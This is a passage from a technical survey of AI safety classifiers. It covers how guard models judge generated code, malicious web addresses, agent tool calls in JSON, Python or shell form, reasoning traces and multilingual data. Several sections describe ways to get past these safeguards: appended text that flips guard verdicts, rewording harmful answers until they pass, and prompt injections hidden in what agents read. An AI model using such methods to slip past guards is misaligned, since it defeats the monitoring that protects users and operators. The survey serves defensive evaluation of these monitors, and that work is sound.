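Kang and colleagues found similar results in other domains, for which they report false-positive rates directly. On workplace items based on IBM's policies, the guard flagged 42.8% of the harmful items and 43.3% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts did not help distinguish the two. The same guard did no better than chance in Shan and colleagues' test on Southeast Asian languages, so the problem is not specific to code.

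F1 makes this hard to see. If a guard flags a random share $q$ of a balanced set, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is $q$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times q}{0.5 + q} = \frac{q}{q + 0.5}$$

A guard that is only guessing can raise its F1 by flagging more often, from 13 at $q = 0.075$ to 50 at $q = 0.5$.

Kang and colleagues compare the two sizes of Llama Guard 3 and conclude that a smaller guard can outperform a larger one, with Code among their examples, but the scores don't support this. The 8-billion-parameter version's F1 and recall imply that it flagged very little, though most of its flags were correct, so it is nearly useless for finding harmful code. The smaller version is worse because it would also block about half of a programmer's harmless code.

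### Checking the response and resisting attacks

Some of the benchmark's items are conversations that include a model's answer. Kang and colleagues compared how 14 guards scored on these conversations and on single requests or statements, leaving out five guards whose scores were too low to compare. F1 was higher on conversations for 12 of the 14 guards on Code and 13 on Cyber. The average improvement was a little over 5%, which the researchers attribute to the extra context.

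This supports running an exchange classifier on generated code, but the gain is small compared with the gap between the Code and Cyber domains. Even the 3-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian, one of the best on Code, scores 21 points lower on Code than on Cyber. The flaw in insecure code is visible only in the response, and seeing the response helps a guard only if it can determine what the program would do.

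Much of the harmful code that guards catch can easily be changed to get past them. Kang and colleagues took items that five leading guards had all flagged and appended text designed to change the verdict. This text included claims that the categories of harm had changed, unrelated reasoning tasks, and instructions on what the guard should answer. They then used automated methods to refine the wording.

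After the attack, Granite Guardian (5B) and a guard that ran on GPT-4o each let through 99% of the harmful Code items. MD-Judge 2 let through 97%, Aegis-Defensive 44% and WildGuard 21%. The GPT-4o guard let through only 37% of the Cyber items under the same kind of attack, so its verdicts on code seem much easier to change. Aegis-Defensive showed the opposite pattern, letting through 77% of the Cyber items. WildGuard may have resisted the attack partly because it flags too much in general, since it flagged 38% of the harmless Instagram items.

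### Malicious web addresses

In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a script to trade cryptocurrency through a platform that has no official API. ChatGPT supplied the address of a fraudulent API, and the script sent the private key of the user's wallet to it. The user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running the script.

Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) measured how often models write code containing malicious web addresses in *Scam2Prompt*. They started from two databases of scam sites and found 28,570 pages that were still readable. Language models turned the text of these pages into ordinary programming requests, and four models released in 2024 wrote code in response. The researchers then submitted every web address in the code to three services that track malicious sites. They counted code as malicious if any service flagged an address in it, and on average 4.24% of the generated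 code met this criterion. Three of the researchers reviewed the requests behind these cases to check that a developer could plausibly have written them.

Chen and colleagues then gave seven models released in 2025 the 1,377 requests that had drawn malicious code from all four earlier models. The newer models produced malicious code between 12.9% and 47.3% of the time. These rates are higher because the requests were chosen for having already drawn malicious code, so they don't mean that the newer models are worse. They do show that the newer models still have the problem.

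These cases don't fit the usual distinction between malicious and insecure code. The person who asks for the script means no harm, and the code may work as described. A third party set the trap, and the only sign of it in the code is an address.

Chen and colleagues report that adding guardrails reduced the risk only to a limited extent. This is unsurprising, because a classifier given only text can't determine who runs a website. It may recognise some scam addresses from its training data, but that data won't include a site that opened last week or show that a genuine one has since changed hands. Scammers also choose names that resemble those of real services. Flagging every unfamiliar address would block a lot of harmless code, including any script that connects to the furniture retailer's stock system.

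The script in the 2024 case had one visible warning sign, which was that it sent a private key to an outside server. This is dangerous no matter who owns the server, and a classifier or a static rule could look for it. A script that only downloaded prices from a scam site would not contain such a sign.

Chen and colleagues recommend extracting the addresses from generated code and checking them against a reputation service, which a provider can update daily without retraining its classifier. The service will still miss some sites. The audit found scam sites that neither database had listed, and the maintainers of one database have since confirmed and added 62 of them. The models had apparently learned these addresses from data collected before August 2024, so many of the sites had probably been running for over a year. The site behind the cryptocurrency theft had also moved to a nearly identical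 address by August 2025.

### Static analysis with CodeShield

CodeShield is the code checker in LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source set of security tools for AI agents. It applies rules written by people rather than using a language model to judge the code. Some rules are regular expressions, which match sequences of characters. Others use Semgrep, which parses code so that a rule can match its structure regardless of spacing or variable names. A rule might match any database command joined to a variable, as in the email example.

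The rules cover more than 50 types of weakness. Chennabasappa and colleagues report seven supported programming languages in their description of the tool and eight elsewhere.

CodeShield checks code in two tiers to save time. A quick scan takes about 60 milliseconds, and if it finds a possible problem, the code goes to a more thorough analysis that takes about 300. In Meta's own use, the quick scan is enough in about 90% of cases. The drawback is that a flaw the quick scan misses never reaches the thorough analysis.

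CodeShield had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79% on hand-labelled code completions. At those rates, it would catch 79 of 100 insecure completions and raise about three false alarms. That is a far better balance than any content guard achieved on the Code domain of *POLY-GUARD*, but the two tests are not comparable. CodeShield was tested on completions written by language models, while *POLY-GUARD* also included biased code and requests for deliberately hidden flaws. The CodeShield test was also small, with 50 completions per language, and some of the tool's developers helped to run it.

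High precision matters because a flag doesn't have to end the conversation. In the email example, CodeShield rejects the first version, the assistant rewrites the query, and CodeShield scans the new one. When a harmless request gets an unsafe answer, the assistant should repair the answer, but most content classifiers can only block it.

Chennabasappa and colleagues say that unsafe code never gets through this loop, but that seems inconsistent with a recall of 79%. The assistant stops as soon as a version passes, whether it has fixed the flaw or only rewritten it in a form that no rule matches. Repeated attempts give it more chances to get a flaw past the rules, even if it isn't trying to.

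The developers acknowledge that CodeShield can miss subtle or context-dependent flaws. Rules are good at finding dangerous code but much worse at detecting that something necessary is missing. For example, a function that displays a customer's invoice may be correct line by line but never check whether the person requesting it is that customer. A reviewer would need to know what the rest of the application does to be sure the check is missing.

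CodeShield also cannot replace a content classifier. A rule about database queries will not detect a threat in the comment above the query. CodeShield would not flag a loan-scoring function that penalises an ethnic group, as long as the function handles its inputs safely. Well-written malware may contain no security flaws, and Chennabasappa and colleagues list the execution of malicious code among the risks they plan to cover later.

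### Bedrock's filters for code

Amazon extended Bedrock Guardrails to code in November 2025, after Kang and colleagues had published their results, so the 37.4% recall on Code is for an earlier version of the service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025) says that the content filters now detect harmful material in comments, variable and function names, and string literals. Customers need the "standard" tier to use these filters on code or to apply denied topics (subjects they have banned) to it.

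AWS's *Code domain support* divides the inputs into descriptions of code in ordinary language, code alone, and mixtures of the two. Its examples give a better idea of what the filters respond to:

| Filter | What the code contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | A Python function with a description that asks for all films with nudity | Flagged as sexual content |
| Prompt attack | A Java string that tells the model to ignore its instructions | Flagged as an attack |
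| Denied topic | A mock settings panel with a comment about red-teaming (attacking a system to test it) | Blocked under the customer's ban on that topic |
| Sensitive information | A comment that names the programmer, and a variable that holds a web address | Detected as a name and a link |

In each of these examples, the evidence is in words or a recognisable item such as an address. AWS says its filters also analyse "programming logic", but no example shows harm that exists only in the logic. The extension is therefore most convincing as a way to find harmful prose in code. A customer who tuned a model to write code without comments or descriptive names would remove much of what these filters respond to.

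The announcement also claims that the safeguards can detect an intent to inject malicious code, and that denied topics can help protect against vulnerabilities. A customer defines a denied topic with a description and some sample phrases, so this is still content classification. It could catch a request to exploit a known vulnerability, but is unlikely to find the flaw in the email query, whose only topic is looking up users.

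The examples also suggest that false alarms might come from harmless code that mentions a banned topic. A programmer building parental controls has a good reason to list films with nudity. The comment in the settings panel says that the function would *not* reveal sensitive data, but it is close enough to the banned topic for the filter to block it.

Bedrock's sensitive-information filter can mask the web addresses it detects, which can stop a program from working, whereas masking a name in a sentence rarely does much damage. The filter also doesn't determine whether an address is safe, so it would treat the scam site from the 2024 theft the same as Amazon's home page.

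Neither the announcement nor the documentation gives detection or false-alarm rates. Kang and colleagues have released their data and code, so a customer can test the current filters on the Code domain. The test would be more useful if it scored biased and insecure code separately and included harmless programs from the customer's own work, to see how many of these the filters block.

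## Tables, JSON, tool calls, reasoning traces and writing style

An AI agent is a model that can call tools, such as a booking system or a search engine, and a guard model can check each call before it runs. Many guards for agents were trained on calls in one format, the tool's name followed by a JSON object with its arguments (the values the tool needs, such as a hotel and a date). But coding agents send most of their actions through one or two general tools that run any Python code or shell command the agent writes, so the guard has to classify a string of code.

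Guards will probably have to check more tool calls written as code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares code with JSON on 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. All five Anthropic models and the three newest generations of GPT were at least as accurate with code as with JSON, while three older GPT models were less accurate with code. On tasks that needed twelve or more calls in sequence, code scored 18.8 points higher, which gives developers a good reason to switch.

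### One booking in four forms

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), who work at the security company Kontext, tested in *TOOLROSETTA* whether a guard's verdict changes when an agent writes the same action differently. They used TS-Bench, a collection of labelled agent steps that *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced. Each step contains the user's request, the history so far, the available tools, and the agent's proposed next action and short rationale for it.

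The table shows an invented hotel booking in each form.

| Form | Tool | Input |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | `reserve_hotel` | `{"hotel": "Riverside", "nights": 2}` |
| Python | `execute_python` | `{"code": "reserve_hotel(hotel='Riverside', nights=2)"}` |
| Shell | `execute_bash` | `{"command": "reserve_hotel --hotel Riverside --nights 2"}` |
| Prose | none | I will now book 2 nights at Riverside. |

The request, history and rationale stay the same in all four. A further version keeps the JSON call and drops the rationale.

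A program writes the Python and shell versions, and a parser converts each back into a tool name and arguments. The researchers exclude any step whose result differs from the original. Of 7,182 steps, 6,764 had machine-readable arguments, and all of those passed this round-trip check. Each rewritten action is therefore the same as the original and its label still applies, which cannot be guaranteed with machine translation.

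A guard can also change its verdict for reasons unrelated to the action's form. Hosted models don't always give the same answer twice, and the Python and shell versions add a tool to the list the guard receives. To measure these effects, the researchers ran two placebo versions. One adds a space after the action, and the other adds the extra tool's description but leaves the action unchanged. TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues trained, changed 3.4% of its verdicts on one dataset when the space was added. Under the shell form it changed 19.4%, 15.6 percentage points more than under the matching placebo.

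The main results come from two datasets. In AgentDojo, the user's task is harmless, and the danger is a prompt injection, which is an instruction an attacker has hidden in something the agent reads. In this dataset, 352 of the 1,220 usable steps are unsafe. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful, and 512 of the 718 usable steps are unsafe.

### False alarms under the shell form

The table shows results on AgentDojo, with changes in percentage points. The first five guards specialise in agents, and the other two are general-purpose models instructed to act as guards.

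| Guard | False-positive rate, JSON | Change, Python | Change, shell | Change in recall, shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron (8B) | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent (7B) | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard (7.6B) | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| StepGuard (4B) | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

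The main failure was overblocking. Four of the five specialised guards blocked far more harmless actions when they were in shell form, and all five caught at least as many unsafe ones.

TS-Guard is the most informative case because it was accurate on JSON. Its false-positive rate rose from 7.8% in JSON to 29% in the shell form. If the errors were independent, an agent that takes ten harmless steps would have about a 44% chance of finishing without a false alarm in JSON and a 3% chance in shell. On ASB, a third dataset that also supplied part of TS-Guard's training data, the false-positive rate rose by 37.8 percentage points.

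Safiron's recall more than doubled, from 31% to 66%, but its false-positive rate reached 63%, so it was flagging about two-thirds of all actions, safe or not. AgentDoG was barely usable even in JSON, where it blocked 63% of harmless actions. Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent are designed to judge whole plans or histories, so these results are better evidence of their stability than of their quality.

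StepGuard may have held steady because training on pairs of different actions in the same context taught it to respond to what an action does. It also receives a parsed record of the call, but so do Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, and that didn't help them. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five guards are too few to identify the cause. Some of StepGuard's individual verdicts still changed. On AgentHarm, the shell form led it to miss 10 unsafe steps it had previously caught and to block 8 harmless ones it had passed, but changes in the other direction offset these.

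The commercial frontier models' error rates changed little. The largest change was 3.4 percentage points, in Gemini's false positive rate on AgentHarm, which is about 7 of the 206 harmless steps.

One small open model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, became more permissive. Its false-positive rate on AgentHarm fell by 5.8 points with the shell form and 4.9 with the Python form, while its recall stayed about the same. This is an improvement, but it amounts to only 10 to 12 steps and did not appear on AgentDojo.

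Removing the agent's rationale also changed many verdicts. On AgentDojo, Claude raised fewer false alarms without it, apparently because the rationale often repeats the injected instruction, while AgentDoG's false-alarm rate rose by 11.9 points. In a separate control on AgentHarm, removing the rationale lowered Gemini's recall by 4.4 points when the user's request was also withheld, but did not lower it when the request was included. The rationale probably helps a guard most when the guard isn't given the user's request.

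The experiment uses one tidy style for each form, a single call with all its values written out. Real agents also write loops, store values in variables and chain commands together. The specialised guards may do worse on such code, and the larger models may not remain stable on it.

### Ordinary guards and structured data

Content guards such as Llama Guard miss many unsafe tool calls, even when the calls are written in JSON. Mou and colleagues measured the share of unsafe steps that three guards caught in each dataset. They counted "controversial" steps as unsafe.

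| Guard | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 81.3% | 15.5% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 85.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% |
| TS-Guard | 97.0% | 93.9% | 89.5% |

All three datasets use the same format, so JSON can't be the main reason for the low scores. In AgentHarm the user's request is openly harmful, which a content guard can recognise. In AgentDojo the unsafe action may be an ordinary payment or email that the user never asked for. Its wording is harmless, so a guard can detect the problem only by comparing the action with the request and the history.

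TS-Guard's training covers this comparison directly. For each step, the guard decides whether the user's request is harmful, whether the action follows from an attacker's instruction, and whether the action is unsafe. It receives a reward of 1, minus one third for each wrong answer. The training set had only 2,193 steps, so a provider with a modest labelling budget could try something similar.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, give structured data a larger role. They collected successful runs by agents, had a program insert one of 12 kinds of fault into each, and cut the record off at that point. This produced more than 1,000 test cases, on which they ran 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialised guards. They then checked which other skills went with good performance:

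| Other benchmark | Correlation with *TraceSafe* |
|---|---|
| Finding claims that the underlying JSON data doesn't support | 0.80 |
| Programming | 0.63 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 0.05 |

(The first figure is 0.79 in the abstract.) A model's resistance to jailbreaks is evidently a poor predictor of how well it monitors tool calls.

Chen and colleagues conclude that skill with structured data is the main bottleneck, but the correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because seven of the 12 faults are technical errors, such as an invented tool name, an unnecessary argument or a missing data type. A model that is good at comparing JSON with a description will find more of these. The study also never changed the format while keeping the content fixed. ToolRosetta did, and the results of the stronger general-purpose models hardly changed.

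Most of the guards were also close to guessing when they had to answer only "safe" or "unsafe", with no list of risks:

| Model | Unsafe traces flagged | Harmless traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 4% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 14% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 83% |

(The first column averages the paper's scores for the 12 faults, because the paper's own averages appear to include the harmless traces by mistake.) The abstract says that general-purpose models consistently outperform specialised guards, but this comparison doesn't support that. Neither group is much use, since the specialised guards flag almost nothing and most of the general-purpose models flag almost everything.

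Changing the question helped some models a great deal. Qwen3-14B flagged 86% of harmless traces when it had to choose between "safe" and "unsafe", but only 16% when it could choose between four named kinds of risk and "benign". Its score on unsafe traces fell only from 88% to 83%. GPT-5 mini flagged nearly everything with the first question, but with the second it identified the right kind of risk in only about 10% of unsafe traces. A provider would have to test each model with the exact wording it plans to use.

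### Stories, bullet points and tables

Style can affect a guard even when the text is ordinary English prose. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each of 100 model responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. People who labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time.

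The table shows how many of the 50 harmful responses each of four safety judges missed. (A safety judge is a guard model that researchers use to score other models' answers.)

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier (13B) | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

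Retelling responses as stories raised the miss rate by 0.24 for the HarmBench classifier, 0.20 for ShieldGemma and 0.10 for WildGuard. (The paper's text gives WildGuard's increase as 0.12, but in its results 0.12 is the rate WildGuard reached.) WildGuard's increase is only five extra misses and could be chance, but the other two are probably too large for that. All three classifiers also raised fewer false alarms on stories, so the narrative style seems to have made them less likely to flag anything. Llama Guard 3, by contrast, raised three more false alarms.

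With bullet points, all four judges became more accurate, but only by one or two responses in 100, so it is safest to assume that bullet points made no difference.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a table's layout. The tests with bullet points come closest, but each bullet point is a phrase that makes sense on its own. In a table or a CSV file (plain text with values separated by commas), a cell may contain only "500", and its meaning depends on a column heading many lines earlier. If a guard checks a long answer in pieces, the heading and the cell might never be in the same piece. The furniture retailer can therefore learn very little from the bullet-point results about how well a guard would check its price lists.

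Demirkiran and Ernstberger's method would suit this question. A program could write the same records as sentences, JSON, CSV and a Markdown table, then parse each version back to confirm that the records had not changed. Any difference in the classifier's verdicts beyond what a placebo causes would come from the layout.

### Training for consistent scores

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained guard models to give every paraphrase of a response the same score. Their guards score safety from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as unsafe. One guard scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", at 0.41.

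The method needs no human labels. A language model writes several paraphrases of a response and discards those that it judges to have a different meaning. The guard scores the rest, and a formula turns these scores into one target, $\hat{p}$. Training then reduces the average distance between the $n$ scores and the target:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

The choice of target matters a lot. Suppose five paraphrases have scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.50, so training towards the mean would pull three "unsafe" scores up to the threshold. Pinneri and Louizos instead check whether the scores have a long tail on one side. They convert each score to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and compute the skewness from the quartiles:

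$$B = \frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

In this example, $B$ is about 0.8, which means the high scores form the tail. The target is the 25th percentile, or 0.25, and training pushes the two high scores down. If the low scores formed the tail, the target would be the 75th percentile. If the scores were roughly symmetric, it would be the 40th percentile, which leans slightly towards "unsafe".

With the mean as the target, the guards drifted towards calling everything safe, so they changed their verdicts less often but became less accurate.

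The skew-aware target worked better. In the table, the flip rate is the share of responses with at least one paraphrase that received the opposite verdict. Accuracy is measured on BeaverTails, which has human labels.

| Guard | Flip rate, before | Flip rate, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
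| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8B) | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

Each flip rate is an average over three groups of responses: those the guard confidently classified as safe, those it confidently classified as unsafe, and those in between. Before training, fewer than 1% of the confidently safe responses had a paraphrase that flipped the guard's label, compared with 36% to 75% of the confidently unsafe ones. Rewording therefore often got a harmful answer past the guard, and did so more often than the average flip rate suggests.

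The researchers also tested styles not included in the training (Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk). Flips among confidently unsafe responses fell for all six guards. But flips among confidently safe responses rose for three of the six, including the larger Granite Guardian, where they rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. The training apparently made some guards more likely to flag harmless text in odd styles.

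The weakest part of the method is its check that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. A small model, Qwen 1.5 with 4 billion parameters, both wrote the paraphrases and filtered them. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning. The filter reached the reported precision above 90% only at a setting where it found fewer than 7% of the true matches.

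In one of the paper's examples, the filter accepted "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in". Training brought Llama Guard 3's scores for the two sentences closer together, from 0.90 and 0.21 to 0.44 and 0.12, but the guard then classified the first sentence, an ordinary security instruction, as unsafe.

Because the training uses no labels, it can also spread an existing mistake. If a guard wrongly passes most versions of a harmful answer, the target score will be high, and training will teach the guard to pass the rest. Using a program to write the versions and parse them back would at least avoid false paraphrases. A developer could then train a guard to give a JSON call and its shell version the same score, knowing that both mean the same thing. *Guarding the Meaning* covers only paraphrased text, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on these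 formats.

### Reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace can contain harmful content even when the answer doesn't. For example, a model may work out how someone could carry out a harmful request and then refuse to help.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guards on prompts, reasoning traces and final responses. They ran 1,993 English and Chinese prompts through two open models and two versions of the same models altered to suppress refusals. This gave 5,000 usable sets of prompt, trace and response. Three larger models labelled each part by majority vote. The table shows F1 scores.

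| Guard | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Final responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 85.5 | 71.8 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 88.3 | 72.0 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| PolyGuard (8B) | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |

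Fourteen of the 18 guards scored highest on prompts and lowest on traces. The scores for prompts aren't directly comparable with the others, because 57% of the prompts are unsafe, compared with 46% of the traces and 45% of the responses. A guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 73 on prompts and 63 on traces. Llama Guard 3 did no better than this baseline on either, and WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 scored below it on traces.

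Traces and responses have nearly the same share of unsafe items, so the gap between a classifier's scores on the two is more meaningful. The gap is 8 to 11 points for the three sizes of Qwen3Guard and only about 2 for PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard. Increasing model size alone doesn't close it, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores almost the same on traces as the smallest version.

Part of the difficulty may be that a trace can describe a harmful request to explain why the model should refuse it, and a guard may not distinguish this from planning to fulfil the request. The labels may also be less reliable on traces, because the models that assigned them faced the same problem. People reviewed only the items where none of the evidence quoted by the majority of these models matched the text.

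Guards were much worse at locating the harm than at detecting it. Wu and colleagues compared the passages guards cited as evidence with those the labelling models had chosen. The best guard, YuFeng-XGuard, had an F1 of 14.9 for the words it picked out from traces. A provider that wanted to show users the reasoning couldn't rely on such a guard to remove only the harmful part, so it would have to hide the whole trace.

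### Converting output before classification

Converting the text into a canonical form first eliminates some of these failures. For tool calls, Demirkiran and Ernstberger wrote a parser of about forty lines that turns the Python or shell version back into the original JSON call. The guard then receives the original JSON, so the shell form no longer causes false alarms.

This is exact only because the researchers' own program wrote the commands in a form that could be reversed, and they say that the parser is no defence against arbitrary code. An agent might instead write:

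`for h in shortlist: reserve_hotel(hotel=h, nights=2)`

A parser can find the call to the booking tool, but it can't determine which hotels the agent will book without the contents of `shortlist`. A system could avoid this problem by pausing the code at each booking call, when the hotel's name is known, and checking the call then. That works for tools the provider controls but is harder for commands that act directly on files or the network.

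Even a simple conversion can lose details. The shell command in the hotel example doesn't show whether 2 is a number or text, so a parser may have to check the tool's definition. CSV has the same weakness and also needs an extra convention to represent nested data.

Prose is even harder to convert back. For the prose version of each action, a language model wrote one sentence that contained every argument word for word. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then recovered the original call exactly from 1,745 of the 1,921 sentences (91%). Most of the errors were small, such as including the sentence's full stop in the last value, but even that can make a file name wrong. Ordinary writing is also much less explicit than these sentences.

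Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) propose a more general conversion, called the Structure Rewriting guardrail, in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*. A language model rewrites the user's input, including any images, as a plain English instruction. The system then checks whether the protected model refuses that instruction. The researchers chose plain English because it is well represented in safety training. According to their abstract, the guardrail made models refuse significantly more harmful inputs without refusing too many harmless ones.

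This method's guarantee depends on the rewritten instruction meaning the same as the original. If it does, a safe response to one implies that the other is safe too. But a language model does the rewriting, and no parser can confirm that it kept the meaning. It might soften a request, leave out a condition or fail to interpret the input. Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriting model at least as capable as the one it protects, and they used the same model for both in their tests. This reduces the risk that the protected model can interpret something the rewriter missed, but it adds another call to a large model for every request.

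The guardrail rewrites prompts, but the furniture retailer needs to check responses. If the retailer's tuned model always returns the same few fields, a fixed template can turn `{"branch": "Leeds", "opens": "08:00"}` into "The Leeds branch opens at 08:00" without losing information, and the guard can check that sentence alone. If the output has no fixed structure, the provider would need a language model to convert it, and the guard should check both the original and the converted text.

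## Training classifiers to cover more languages

Unlike the retailer's JSON, the health charity's Hausa messages cannot be turned into English by a fixed template without losing information. The provider can either translate each message with a model that sometimes makes mistakes or train its classifier to judge Hausa directly. Training requires examples labelled safe or unsafe, and very few exist in Hausa.

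Developers have tried five ways to address this shortage. Some translate English examples, while others train on a few languages and rely on transfer to the rest. Some have language models write local examples, and others generate examples from a detailed written policy. One team translates every message into English before classifying it.

### Translating English safety data

Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard on PolyGuardMix, which has 1.91 million samples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million of them are machine translations of samples from WildGuardMix, the English collection whose test portion became PolyGuardPrompts. TowerInstruct, an open translation model, translated the samples into the nine languages it supports, and NLLB, another open model, translated them into the rest. The other 0.43 million samples are real conversations between people and chatbots.

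Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o assigned harm categories to the English originals, and a larger Llama model helped to settle disagreements. The researchers then copied the labels to every translation. GPT-4o alone labelled the real conversations, because Llama Guard 3 did poorly outside English. The larger Llama model tended to flag more harm than the other two, so the final labels lean towards "unsafe".

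Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on this data. The table compares F1 scores for two sizes.

| PolyGuard version | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, other | RTP-LX, English | RTP-LX, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 93.9 | 86.4 | 91.3 | 83.2 |
| 0.5B | 94.4 | 73.6 | 92.3 | 71.6 |

Both versions were trained on the same examples, and the smaller one performs just as well in English. It scores about 12 points lower in the other languages, probably because its base model is weaker in them. A provider that tested only in English would see no reason to pay for the larger version.

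Both test sets include languages that PolyGuardMix lacks, such as Swahili and Bengali in MultiJail. But training on a language doesn't guarantee good detection in it either. On the collections of toxic text described earlier, the 7B version did better in Ukrainian, which its training data lacks, than in Thai, which it includes. (The Thai texts may simply be harder.)

Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, tried to make translated data less American. Their team at NVIDIA started with the 30,000 English training samples in Aegis 2.0 and processed them in five steps:

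1. A language model picked out the samples tied to a particular place or culture, about a quarter of the total.
2. A second model, Mixtral 8x22B, rewrote these samples in English for each target culture. The team chose it partly because it doesn't refuse to rewrite harmful text.
3. A panel of four models labelled the rewritten samples, and the team dropped any whose majority label differed from the original label.
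4. Google Translate converted all the samples into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai.
5. The team translated each sample back into English and dropped it if an earlier guard labelled the two English versions differently.

The last step removes translations that lose the original's harmful meaning. In the paper's example, a question about picking a lock comes back from Hindi as a harmless question about opening one. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the check also discards good translations when the mistake occurs in translating them back. It can also keep a bad translation if translating it back happens to restore the original meaning.

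A more serious drawback is in the third step, where the team drops samples whose labels change. A label should change if a remark is harmless in the United States but dangerous in India. A guard trained on this data can therefore learn to recognise Indian identity cards, but not that the same behaviour can be harmless in one country and harmful in another.

The dataset has 386,661 samples in nine languages, including synthetic jailbreaks. Only about 48,000 of the 339,000 training samples are culturally specific. The filters removed more than a quarter of the culturally specific samples (the 7,400 originals would have made almost 67,000 across nine languages) but less than 1% of the generic ones. GPT-4o rated the remaining adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average, and some were superficial or left the text unchanged.

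The resulting guard, Nemotron Safety Guard v3, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. On the team's multilingual tests, it scores 31% higher than its English-trained predecessor and 1.3% higher than PolyGuard, with about a fifth as much data. Joshi and colleagues also report comparable scores in languages it wasn't trained on, and say that fine-tuning on four languages helped considerably with unseen ones.

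### Qwen3Guard's 119 languages

The Qwen Team combined human-labelled data with prompts that language models wrote for each category of harm. Some prompts come in pairs with similar wording, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the classifier doesn't learn to associate the word "make" with harm. Larger Qwen models labelled the data by vote, with an F1 above 0.9 against human labels. The team then used Qwen-MT to translate the original content into 15 more languages, checked the translations automatically and reviewed a random sample by hand.

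According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the 1.19 million samples are 26.6% Chinese, 21.9% English and 9.9% Korean. Indonesian, Russian, Japanese and Arabic each have about 5%, and German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Thai each have about 3%. These 13 languages supply about 95% of the data. (The report gives all the other languages 5.64%, but its separate figures for prompts and responses add up to 4.64%, which also makes the total 100%.)

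This leaves about 55,000 samples for the other 106 languages, or roughly 520 each if the team had spread them evenly. The actual split is probably far less even. If the original content was in Chinese and English, translating it into 15 more languages would give 17 languages a steady supply of examples. Qwen3Guard would then have few or no safety examples for the remaining 102 languages, which are 86% of those it supports.

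In those languages, the guard depends on its base model, Qwen3, which can to some extent connect the meaning of the text to verdicts learned mostly in Chinese and English. On RTP-LX, a larger base model raised scores far more in the less common languages than in English, so much of the coverage seems to come from the base model's ability in each language.

That skill isn't always enough, as the guard's weak results in Swahili and on *UbuntuGuard*'s African-language dialogues showed. The figure of 119 therefore better reflects how many languages Qwen3Guard can read to some degree than how many it can reliably detect harm in.

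### Choosing training languages by cluster

*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) deliberately relies on transfer between languages. Its guard is built on XLM-R, an encoder trained on text in 100 languages. An encoder turns text into numbers instead of generating text, so a small extra layer can convert those numbers into "safe" or "unsafe".

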